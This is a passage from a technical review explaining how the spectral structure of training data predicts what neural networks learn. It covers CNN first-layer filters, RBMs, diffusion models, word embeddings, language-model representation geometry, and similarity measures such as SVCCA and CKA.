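The first layer of a convolutional network is easier to study because its filters act directly on small patches of the image, before any nonlinear function. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how strongly the filters respond to each principal component of those patches. For filters $w_1, \dots, w_K$ and a component $u_i$, they define the energy $e_i$ by

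$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^\top u_i)^2$$

A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 components, so the "energy profile" is a list of 27 numbers. The profiles of VGG networks trained from different random starts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other. Correlations between VGG and ResNet profiles were 0.80 to 0.92, even though the two networks have quite different designs. The trained networks' profiles had little relation to those of the random starting filters.

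Two experiments contradict the explanation that networks learn these filters because they are good for recognising objects. When Chowers and Weiss fixed the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the other layers, deep networks performed about as well as before. When they trained networks on random labels, the energy profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from real labels. Random labels contain no information about objects, so the shared profile must come from the images and the training method. A match between first-layer filters and the principal components of the data is therefore not evidence that the network has found features useful for its task.

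Chowers and Weiss derived the profile for a simple linear convolutional network. They assume that the labels are uncorrelated with every single patch component, which is nearly true of the real datasets they checked. A finite dataset still contains small chance correlations, whose size is proportional to $\lambda_i$, the standard deviation of the patches along component $i$. Training on these gives, with step size $\eta$,

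$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

The numerator is the same kind of growth factor as in Hacohen and Weinshall's theorem. For three components and a step size of 0.005, the formula gives these relative energies:

| Standard deviation of the patches | After 1 step | After 200 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 10 |

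Early in training, the filters respond most to the strongest component. In the limit of long training, they respond most to the weakest, which exactly cancels the differences in variance and whitens the patches. Training normally stops in between, which explains why the measured profiles peak at intermediate components.

The formula's profiles correlated with those of real nonlinear networks at between 0.90 and 0.96. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that fitted best, so this tests the shape of the profile but not its timing. They also confirmed that the filters partly whiten the images. First-layer outputs 10 pixels apart had a correlation of about 0.2, compared with more than 0.5 for random filters.

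They then stretched all patches along one component, and the formula still predicted the new profile. But when they relabelled the images according to how strongly each contained the 15th component, the profiles for real and random labels no longer resembled each other. Labels can therefore affect the first layer, but in ordinary image datasets they are too weakly related to single patch components to have much effect. The profile also doesn't determine the individual filters, since many different sets of filters have the same profile.

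Labels do affect how quickly the whole network learns. Hacohen and Weinshall found that linear networks learned random labels more slowly than real ones, but that this delay disappeared when the images were whitened. They attribute the delay to real classes depending more on the leading components. To test this in nonlinear networks, they built datasets in which only the first 10, 50 or 500 components determined the label. The networks learned faster when fewer components determined the label, whether or not the labels resembled the real classes.

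### Generative models

Generative models learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, usually without labels. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is an older type of generative model, with a layer of visible units for the data, a layer of hidden units, and one weight matrix connecting them. It assigns a probability to each combination of unit values, and training makes the real data more probable.

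Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2017), in *Spectral dynamics of learning in restricted Boltzmann machines*, calculated how the SVD of the weight matrix changes while the weights are small. The singular vectors rotate until they line up with the principal components of the data. If a component has variance $V$ and the noise in each unit has variance 1, the matching singular value $s$ then follows

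$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s\left(V - \frac{1}{1-s^2}\right)$$

Each component grows in proportion to its current size $s$, as in the two-layer linear formula. But here a component grows only if its variance $V$ is above 1, and it levels off at $s=\sqrt{1-1/V}$. A component with a variance of 4 levels off at about 0.87, while one with a variance of 0.9 shrinks to zero.

The test used the MNIST digits and a network with 400 hidden units. After one epoch, the ten leading singular vectors of the weights, viewed as images, looked the same as the principal components. After ten epochs, the singular vectors had visibly changed. The linear theory also predicted that only about the first 50 modes would strengthen, but after long training the network had strengthened about 250.

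In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024), Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues explain how an RBM can move beyond the principal components. In one example, the data form four clusters around two overlapping patterns and their mirror images. The principal components are the sum and the difference of the two patterns. The RBM learns the sum first, which splits the data into two groups, and then the difference, which separates all four clusters. No cluster lies along either component, so the components describe the steps of learning better than they describe the clusters. Bachtis and colleagues found similar sudden transitions when training on real data. *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2024) uses a method that skips the earliest of these transitions, which make the gradient harder to estimate.

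#### The Ising test

A more precise comparison comes from de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch (2020), in *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize*. They trained an RBM on simulated states of the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins in which each spin is +1 or −1 and neighbours tend to agree. The grid had 6,400 spins. They took the space spanned by the 200 leading singular vectors of the weights, and the space spanned by the 200 leading principal components of the data. If $P_{\text{trained}}$ and $P_{\text{data}}$ are the matrices that project onto these spaces, the eigenvalues of

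$$P_{\text{data}}\,P_{\text{trained}}\,P_{\text{data}}$$

measure how well the spaces line up. They are the squared overlaps between matching directions in the two spaces.

Of the 200 eigenvalues that could have been 1, 177 were above 0.8 and only two were close to zero. For two random spaces of this size, the average would be about 0.03 and hardly any would exceed 0.12, so chance can't explain the match. But the network may not have needed to learn much to produce this match. The trained weights had almost the same singular values as a fixed matrix that averages blocks of neighbouring spins, with the block size chosen for the best agreement. Such a matrix would also respond most to smooth patterns, which are the leading components of Ising data. The test would be more informative if it included the fixed matrix as a baseline.

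De Mello Koch and colleagues also used the principal components to calculate weights directly from data. Judging by sample images, a network that started from these weights and trained for 10 epochs reconstructed photographs of flowers better than one that started from random weights and trained for 1,000 epochs.

#### Diffusion models

*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) tested this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It showed that in linear versions, the time needed to learn a component is roughly inversely proportional to its variance. Nonlinear fully connected networks trained on artificial Gaussian data nearly followed this relationship. The effect was weaker on small photographs of faces, where a component with a hundredth of the variance took about nine times as long to learn if its variance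 had to rise during training, and about five times as long if it had to fall. Outlines of faces appeared before fine details.

In a convolutional U-Net, a standard design for image diffusion models, this order essentially disappeared. All the components whose variance had to rise rose together, and images generated early in training showed locally consistent patches instead of outlines. Wang and Pehlevan think this happens because small filters tie neighbouring pixels together, so many components of the whole image grow at once. Networks with 4 channels (filters per layer) kept more of the order than networks with 128. These results limit how far Hacohen and Weinshall's findings extend, although they studied classifiers and measured accuracy instead of the variance of generated images. For convolutional networks, the components of small patches may be a better guide than those of whole images.

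### When the learned vectors differ from the data's

Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023), in *SpecXAI*, trained a nonlinear autoencoder on images of a randomly rotated white square on a black background. The leading singular vectors of the data look like discs and rings because they combine squares at every angle, but the network's look much more like squares.

However, the two sets of vectors describe different things. A ReLU network acts as a linear map for any given input, because the input determines which units are active. Druc and colleagues decomposed this map for individual images, while the data's SVD covers all images together. The difference between the vectors shows that the network adapts its response to each image, but it doesn't rule out a disc-like pattern in the network's average response. In fact, when they let each layer add constants, called biases, the last layer's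 biases closely resembled the data's leading singular vector. The biases produced most of the square, and the map's singular vectors only corrected its edges.

A nonlinear network can also learn a direction that the data's SVD cannot detect even with unlimited data. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, built a dataset with two special directions. The inputs vary most along the first. The coordinate along the second tends to be positive when the first coordinate is far from zero in either direction, and negative when the first is close to zero. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, and the second has the same variance as the surrounding noise, so no principal component isolates the second direction.

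A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit learns only the first direction. With a ReLU unit and enough examples, the learned weights overlap with both the first and second directions. A unit with the S-shaped tanh function, though also nonlinear, learns only the first direction in this example. Conde Mendes and colleagues used the learned weights to predict whether an input's position along the second direction was positive or negative. The linear network did no better than chance and the ReLU network did much better, even though the linear network reconstructed the inputs more accurately.

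## Text statistics: predicting the geometry of word and context representations

For images, the principal components of the inputs predict the start of training better than its end. For text, researchers instead decompose tables of counts, such as how often two words appear near each other. These counts determine almost everything the simplest language-learning networks learn. Large language models learn much more, but their word representations show many of the same patterns.

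### Word embeddings as a compressed table of counts

A word embedding is a vector, usually with a few hundred coordinates, that represents a word. The word2vec method learns embeddings by training a small network to distinguish word pairs that appear close together in a text from random pairs. Each pair gets a score $x$, the inner product of a vector for the first word and a vector for the second. The network estimates the probability that the pair came from the text, rather than from random pairing, as $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

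Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, calculated the best score for each pair. If a pair appears $a$ times among the real pairs and $b$ times among the random ones, training maximises $a\log\sigma(x) + b\log\sigma(-x)$, which is largest at $x = \log(a/b)$. With $k$ random pairs for every real one, this becomes

$$x_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} - \log k$$

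Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ if they do so three times as often. Since every score is an inner product, the table of scores is the product of two embedding matrices. Training word2vec therefore amounts to factorising the PMI table.

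This holds exactly only if the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, which in practice they don't. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million pairs, while the embeddings might have 200 dimensions. The SVD gives the closest table that 200 dimensions can produce, but it counts errors on all pairs equally, whereas word2vec gives more weight to frequent pairs. The SVD also can't handle pairs that never occur together, because their PMI is minus infinity, so Levy and Goldberg set all negative entries to zero first.

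The SVD embeddings of Wikipedia text were at least as good as word2vec's for judging which words are similar, but worse for completing analogies. With 15 random pairs for each real one, the SVD embeddings missed the best possible value of word2vec's training objective by about 266%, while word2vec missed it by 6% to 8%. So the leading singular vectors of this table are not quite what word2vec learns.

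### The matrix whose eigenvectors word2vec learns

*The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) studied embeddings close to zero, where training usually starts. There, the training objective reduces to finding the leading singular vectors of a matrix computed from the data. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a theory of the whole training process in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*.

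They replaced the word2vec loss with a simpler function that is nearly equal to it when scores are small. For a single pair, the simplified loss is $a(x^2/4 - x) + b(x^2/4 + x)$, and the best score is $2(a-b)/(a+b)$. Writing this for the whole vocabulary gives the matrix

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

A pair that occurs three times as often as expected by chance scores 1, close to its PMI of 1.10. A pair that never occurs scores −2 instead of minus infinity, so absent pairs no longer dominate the fit.

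Karkada and colleagues also assumed that training gives every pair the same weight, which word2vec's usual settings approximate by playing down frequent words. They gave each word one vector, where word2vec has two. Minimising the loss then means making the inner products of the embeddings as close as possible to $M^\star$. This matrix is symmetric, so its singular vectors are its eigenvectors. If $\lambda_k$ is its $k$-th largest eigenvalue and $v_k(i)$ is the entry for word $i$ in the matching eigenvector, the best $d$-dimensional embedding is

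$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\big)$$

The formula fixes the arrangement of the words but not the axes, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every inner product unchanged.

The network learns the eigenvectors one after another. The variance of the embeddings along eigenvector $k$ follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, with $\lambda_k$ in place of the singular value. Unlike the earlier theory, this one does not require whitened inputs. The proof covers embeddings that start aligned with the eigenvectors. For small random starting weights, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that they expect can be made rigorous. Stopping training early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions, since both keep only the leading eigenvectors.

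The test of the theory used 2 billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 and 200-dimensional embeddings. Ordinary word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies correctly. The simplified version reached 65.1%, and computing the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ directly, without training a network, reached 66.3%. The SVD of the PMI matrix reached 8.4%, or 50.6% with negative entries set to zero. $M^\star$ and the PMI matrix are closely related, so the gap between their scores shows how much a prediction can depend on the exact matrix decomposed.

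The leading components of word2vec also matched those of the simplified version. The words closest to the first component were names such as "scott" and "michael", while the second component concerned government and the third geography. Word2vec's eleventh component, about warfare, matched the simplified version's tenth. By the hundredth component, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme.

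### Analogies as parallelograms

In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The four vectors form an approximate parallelogram, although the training objective doesn't require one. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive this by assuming that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute affects which words occur together independently of the others.

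In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common. Two words that agree on attribute $k$ then have their co-occurrence multiplied by $1+s_k$, and two words that differ have it multiplied by $1-s_k$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

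where $\alpha_i^k$ is +1 if word $i$ has the attribute and −1 if it doesn't. Apart from a constant that is the same for all words, each attribute contributes one eigenvector.

Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender 0.2. The vectors are then (0.83, −0.45) for "king", (0.83, 0.45) for "queen", (−0.83, −0.45) for "man" and (−0.83, 0.45) for "woman", and the analogy holds exactly. The royalty eigenvector has the larger eigenvalue because royalty has a stronger effect on which words occur together.

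The parallelograms require the logarithm. Without it, the matrix has additional eigenvectors for combinations of attributes. Each combination's strength is the product of the separate strengths, so a combination of two attributes with strengths 0.6 and 0.5 has strength 0.3 and ranks above an attribute with strength 0.2. In the royalty example, the combined eigenvector gives "queen" and "man" one sign and "king" and "woman" the other, so the four words no longer form a parallelogram.

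On Wikipedia text, embeddings based on the logarithm did complete analogies better than those based on the raw ratio, and adding dimensions did not make them less accurate. The model also explains a puzzling earlier finding that embeddings can still complete analogies after researchers delete every sentence containing the word pairs involved. Information about gender is spread across the co-occurrences of the whole vocabulary, so deleting pairs like "king" and "queen" hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia matrix, accuracy fell only slightly.

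Real attributes are less regular than the model's. Karkada, Simon and colleagues took about 30 pairs of verb forms, such as "went" and "going", and computed the difference between the vectors in each pair. The spectrum of these differences followed the Marchenko-Pastur law with one outlier, which corresponded to the average difference. A few leading eigenvectors made up most of that average, and many of them concerned history or change over time. The direction for verb tense was therefore a mixture of several singular vectors. As they added dimensions, the signal-to-noise ratio rose and then fell.

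Korchinski and colleagues tested their model only on word statistics. Other researchers have found similar linear structure in large language models. This finding is consistent with the theory but doesn't show whether the same statistics cause the structure.

### Circles for months and curves for years

Some properties are continuous instead of yes-or-no. Researchers had found that language models represent the months as a circle and historical years as a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain both in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* by assuming that how often two such words co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart the months or years are. For example, January and March should co-occur as often, relative to chance, as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart.

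The four seasons show how this produces a circle. Suppose the entry in $M^\star$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue, 1.9, has a constant eigenvector, which centring removes. The next two eigenvalues are both 0.9, with eigenvectors proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). These eigenvectors place winter, spring, summer and autumn at equal distances around a circle. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, only the plane is meaningful, and the choice of axes within it is arbitrary. The last eigenvalue, 0.3, has an eigenvector that alternates in sign between neighbouring seasons.

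With more words on the loop, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, the coordinates of a word at position $x$, with $x$ running from −1 to 1 around the loop, are proportional to

$$\big(a_1\cos\pi x,\ a_1\sin\pi x,\ a_2\cos 2\pi x,\ a_2\sin 2\pi x,\ \dots\big), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means slower decay. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so the two leading components show a simple circle and later ones add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve with slightly different wavelengths. It also predicts that a linear formula can recover a year from just a few components, with an error that shrinks as more are included.

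The months and years in Wikipedia text fit the exponential decay well, and their embeddings had the predicted shapes. The theory also predicted the relative amplitudes of the waves correctly, but usually not their absolute size. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. "May" distorted the circle of months because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the components.

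They compared the same predictions with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the first component of Gemma's activations mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. The next components varied slowly across the map, roughly as predicted. Years ending in the same digits also had unexpectedly similar activations, because each digit is a separate token.

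Karkada and colleagues removed from the Wikipedia matrix all information about how often months occur with one another. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, which is enough to place the months. "Ski", for example, occurs more with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

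### Taxonomies from coarse to fine

Many nouns belong to nested categories, as when every sparrow is a bird and every bird is an animal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies how embeddings represent these relations, using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart assume that the average entry in $M^\star$ is positive and falls with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. Their Wikipedia-style word statistics supported this assumption, and the decline was roughly exponential.

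For a tree in which every branch splits in two, they prove that the leading eigenvector has the same sign for all words. Among the eigenvectors that separate branches, those for broader splits have larger eigenvalues. Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. With the decline that Nava and Wyart fitted to their organism words, $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$ for words $d$ steps apart, the calculation gives:

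| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All words together | 3.47 |
| Plants versus animals | 2.71 |
| Flower versus tree | 1.80 |
| Bird versus fish | 1.80 |

This is the same order as in Saxe and colleagues' theory of how children learn categories, but here it comes from how often words appear together rather than from a list of properties.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. Because of the ties, they compared the whole space spanned by the first $k$ eigenvectors with the predicted space, using the average squared overlap. The embeddings matched the predictions much better than they did with the words randomly shuffled. The same was true of the output vectors of Gemma 2B. A language model has one output vector for each token, and the inner product of that vector with the model's final activation gives the token's score as the next token.

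Park and colleagues found earlier that in language models, the difference between a specific concept and its parent, such as "bird" and "animal", is nearly perpendicular to the parent's direction. They argued that this is useful because a model can then change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart's result offers a different explanation. They found nearly the same pattern in embeddings calculated from their fitted decline alone, so a model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to show this geometry, though the geometry may still be useful to it.

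### Which words can follow which contexts

Language models learn to predict the next token from everything before it, and counts of nearby word pairs don't reflect this task. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses a matrix closer to the task, with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context anywhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred matrix $\tilde S$.

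Take four words and four contexts. "She fed the" and "The vet examined the" can lead to "cat" or "dog", while "He parked the" and "She refuelled the" can lead to "car" or "bus". With the words and contexts in that order,

$$\tilde S = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has a single mode, with singular value 2. Its left singular vector, (½, ½, −½, −½), separates animals from vehicles, and its right singular vector separates the contexts in the same way. The words have no category labels, so the distinction comes only from which words can fill the same gap.

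"Cat" and "dog" have identical rows, so no mode distinguishes them. If we add a context that allows only "cat", such as "The kitten grew into a", and a similar one about a puppy that allows only "dog", a second mode appears that contrasts the two words. Its singular value is 1, and the singular value of the animal-vehicle mode rises to 2.12. "Car" and "bus" remain indistinguishable.

The matrix records whether a word can follow a context but not how often, so a context followed by "cat" 99% of the time and "dog" 1% counts the same as one split evenly between them. An SVD of full next-token distributions would take these frequencies into account. The matrix leaves them out because, under the standard training loss, giving a word zero probability means lowering its score relative to the others without limit, while matching the frequencies of possible words takes only finite score differences.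 After very long training, the growing differences dominate, and they depend only on which words are possible.

Earlier work by the same group proved this for a simplified model in which each context's vector can take any value and there are at least as many dimensions as words. The word and context vectors then line up with the singular vectors of the growing part. Zhao and Thrampoulidis approximate the growing part with $\tilde S$. This approximation has been proved accurate only in symmetric cases, but it worked well in their experiments.

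#### Combining singular vectors

Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each mode a concept, but found that most single modes had no clear meaning in real text. They built the matrix for 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and did the same for Wikipedia articles. They then grouped words by the combined signs of their entries in several leading singular vectors. In TinyStories, words with positive entries in the first two vectors were verbs. The third vector separated past-tense from present-tense verbs, and the fifth identified forms ending in "-ing". In the Wikipedia text, combinations of signs isolated groups such as months, numbers and units.

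This makes a single singular vector a poor candidate for a feature, even when the leading vectors together contain useful information. The evidence for combinations of vectors is also fairly weak. Five vectors can have 32 sign patterns, and only some of these produced meaningful groups. Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged the groups by looking at their most typical words, and in part of the work they chose the number of vectors that gave the most interpretable results. They didn't measure how often grouping words along other directions would work equally well.

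They found similar groups in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Its training text was too large for them to decompose $\tilde S$, so they used the singular vectors of the model's output vectors instead. This shows that GPT-2's leading patterns sort words into sensible groups, but not that these patterns match the singular vectors of its data.

#### The order of learning

If the simplified model trains on squared error instead of the standard loss, it becomes equivalent to Saxe and colleagues' two-layer linear network. With very small starting weights, the time to learn a mode is then inversely proportional to its singular value. In the example with six contexts, the model would take about 2.1 times as long to learn to tell cats from dogs as to tell animals from vehicles. With the standard loss, the singular values of the scores keep growing instead of levelling off, but in simulations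 the larger ones still started to grow first.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about plants and animals. After 20 epochs, it had learned which words named animals and which named plants. It learned narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

A more direct test changed the singular values. In a simplified dataset with common and rare classes, the modes that distinguish common classes have larger singular values, and the model learns them first. Down-weighting examples of the common classes made all the singular values equal, and the model learned all the modes at the same time. At least in this small model, the order of learning therefore depends on the singular values rather than on some other difference between the classes.

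### From counts to deep models

The proofs cover embeddings and simplified models with no layers between the words and the output. For the months, years and taxonomies, the researchers calculated the embeddings by decomposing $M^\star$ instead of training word2vec, so those experiments confirm the assumptions about text but not that training finds the same eigenvectors. The evidence for that comes mainly from Karkada, Simon and colleagues' experiments.

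For large language models, the evidence is a match between text statistics and the geometry of the models' representations. None of these studies altered a language model's training text and retrained it to see whether the geometry changed. Such a test would be difficult because the theories predict that deleting a few obvious word pairs will make almost no difference. To remove the circle of months, for example, researchers might have to mask seasonal patterns in how a large part of the vocabulary is used. Another possible explanation is that any model that predicts text well will represent the months as a circle because the months are cyclical. The two explanations overlap, since the cycle of seasons also affects how often words appear together.

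Earlier studies cited by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues give some reason to expect a connection, because language models in those studies learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones. But the simplified next-token model requires at least one dimension per word, and Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a model with fewer dimensions to keep the modes with the largest singular values, but so far they have confirmed this only for squared error on a small artificial dataset.

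Pairwise counts also miss information that depends on three or more words. Suppose a language has four equally common sentences: "red red same", "blue blue same", "red blue different" and "blue red different". The last word depends on whether the two colours match. "Red" occurs equally often with "same" and "different", and so does "blue", so pairwise counts don't capture this rule. The matrix $\tilde S$ does, because each pair of colours is a separate context. However, it treats contexts as unrelated columns, so it can't explain how a model handles a context that the model has never seen.

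Deep models also adjust a word's representation to its context. When Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt that made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. A fixed embedding can't change with context, and their theory doesn't explain how the circle becomes rounder.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Read Out* that a model's word vectors and its activations can also develop at different times. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. WordNet categories such as animals became detectable in the output vectors between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By then, the activations contained information that the outputs did not yet show.

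For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B ranked "is" above the correct "are". When He and colleagues combined the checkpoint's activation for this prompt with the finished model's output vectors, "are" ranked higher. The activation therefore already encoded that the subject was plural, which depends on the sentence's structure and not just its words. Studying the output vectors alone, as Nava and Wyart did, would miss this.

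## Observation: comparing trained networks by their leading activation directions

Researchers can also look for the influence of data by comparing trained networks with one another. If two networks start from different random weights, train on the same data, and develop the same leading patterns in their activations, those patterns probably come from the data or the training method rather than the starting weights. To make the comparison, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how a layer in each arranges them. In terms of the SVD, they compare the left singular vectors of the activations. They don't compare the networks unit by unit because the seventh unit in one has no particular relation to the seventh unit in the other.

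### SVCCA step by step

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis. The method first runs a fixed set of inputs through two networks and records the activations of one layer from each. It then uses an SVD of each activation matrix to find the leading directions that together explain 99% of the variance, and drops the rest as probable noise.

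The next step, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), takes one linear combination of the directions kept from each layer, chosen so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one layer has no directions left. The score is the average of the correlations $\rho_i$ over the $k$ pairs:

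$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Because CCA can rescale directions freely, it counts all directions that pass the cut-off equally, even if one accounts for 50% of the variance and another for 0.5%.

The cut-off matters because CCA alone can't distinguish noise from useful directions. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a layer with 50 directions and two larger layers that both contain those 50. One larger layer adds 150 noise directions, and the other adds 150 useful ones. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations in both comparisons. Dropping low-variance directions separates the two cases if the noise is weak.

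The definition of the cut-off is not entirely clear, however. The main text of *SVCCA* refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up singular values instead of their squares. The two versions can keep different numbers of directions. For the points (2,1), (1,2), (−1,−2) and (−2,−1), an 85% cut-off keeps one direction if it applies to the variance and two if it applies to the singular values.

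### What the first experiments found

Raghu and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and used SVCCA to find the best-matching directions in corresponding layers. When they then restricted a layer of 512 units to its top 25 directions, without retraining, the network classified images almost as accurately as before. When they kept individual units instead, chosen at random or for their high activation, they needed far more than 25. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it tests whether the network can still classify images using only those directions. But the network has only ten outputs, so it may not need many directions in the layers just before them.

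The useful directions were also spread over many units. Keeping the 100 units most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions themselves, which suggests that each direction involves at least five units on average.

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final state. The paper's best-known result is that layers near the input settled first, though the very top layers did not fit this pattern. They tested a practical consequence by freezing the layers one by one during training, starting from the input. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images slightly.

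### How later measures weight the directions

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many canonical directions kept changing long after a network's accuracy had stopped improving. The 100 directions that were most stable midway through training stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept changing. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the changing directions were probably noise, and that a plain average over all directions underestimates how similar two networks are.

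Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives direction $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|$$

where $h_i$ lists the direction's values on all inputs, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ lists the activations of unit $j$. Directions that account for more of the layer's activations therefore count more.

Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks trained on real labels with networks trained on random ones. In the early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar, which agrees with Chowers and Weiss's finding that first-layer filters hardly depend on the labels. In later layers, networks trained on real labels were more similar to one another than networks trained on random labels were. Networks that had memorised the same random labels were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on real labels.

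Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, has no cut-off. It measures how similar each pair of inputs looks to one layer, does the same for the other layer, and compares the two sets of similarities. If $u_i$ and $u'_j$ are the left singular vectors of the two centred activation matrices, and $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_j$ the squared singular values, the linear version equals

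$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}$$

This is a sum of squared overlaps, each weighted by the variance along both directions.

An example with two layers shows the effect of the weights. Each layer has a strong pattern that accounts for 90% of the variance and a weak one that accounts for 10%. The layers share one pattern, and their other patterns are perpendicular to it and to each other.

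| Measure | They share the strong pattern | They share the weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, cut-off at 99% of variance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, cut-off at 85% of variance | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PWCCA (one unit per pattern) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The same pair of layers can thus appear half similar or identical, depending only on the measure and its cut-off.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained from different random starts. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA, and 9.9% or 15.1% with SVCCA, depending on how they averaged the correlations. The PWCCA and SVCCA results are close to chance. They tried a range of cut-offs for SVCCA, and none revealed the layer structure. On transformers, where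 all the layers have the same width, every measure did better than chance.

They also proved that CCA cannot distinguish between representations when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 100 images and 100 independent units, a linear combination of the units can reproduce any list of 100 numbers, so CCA finds a perfect match with any other layer. The same is true of every similarity measure that ignores how much directions are stretched.

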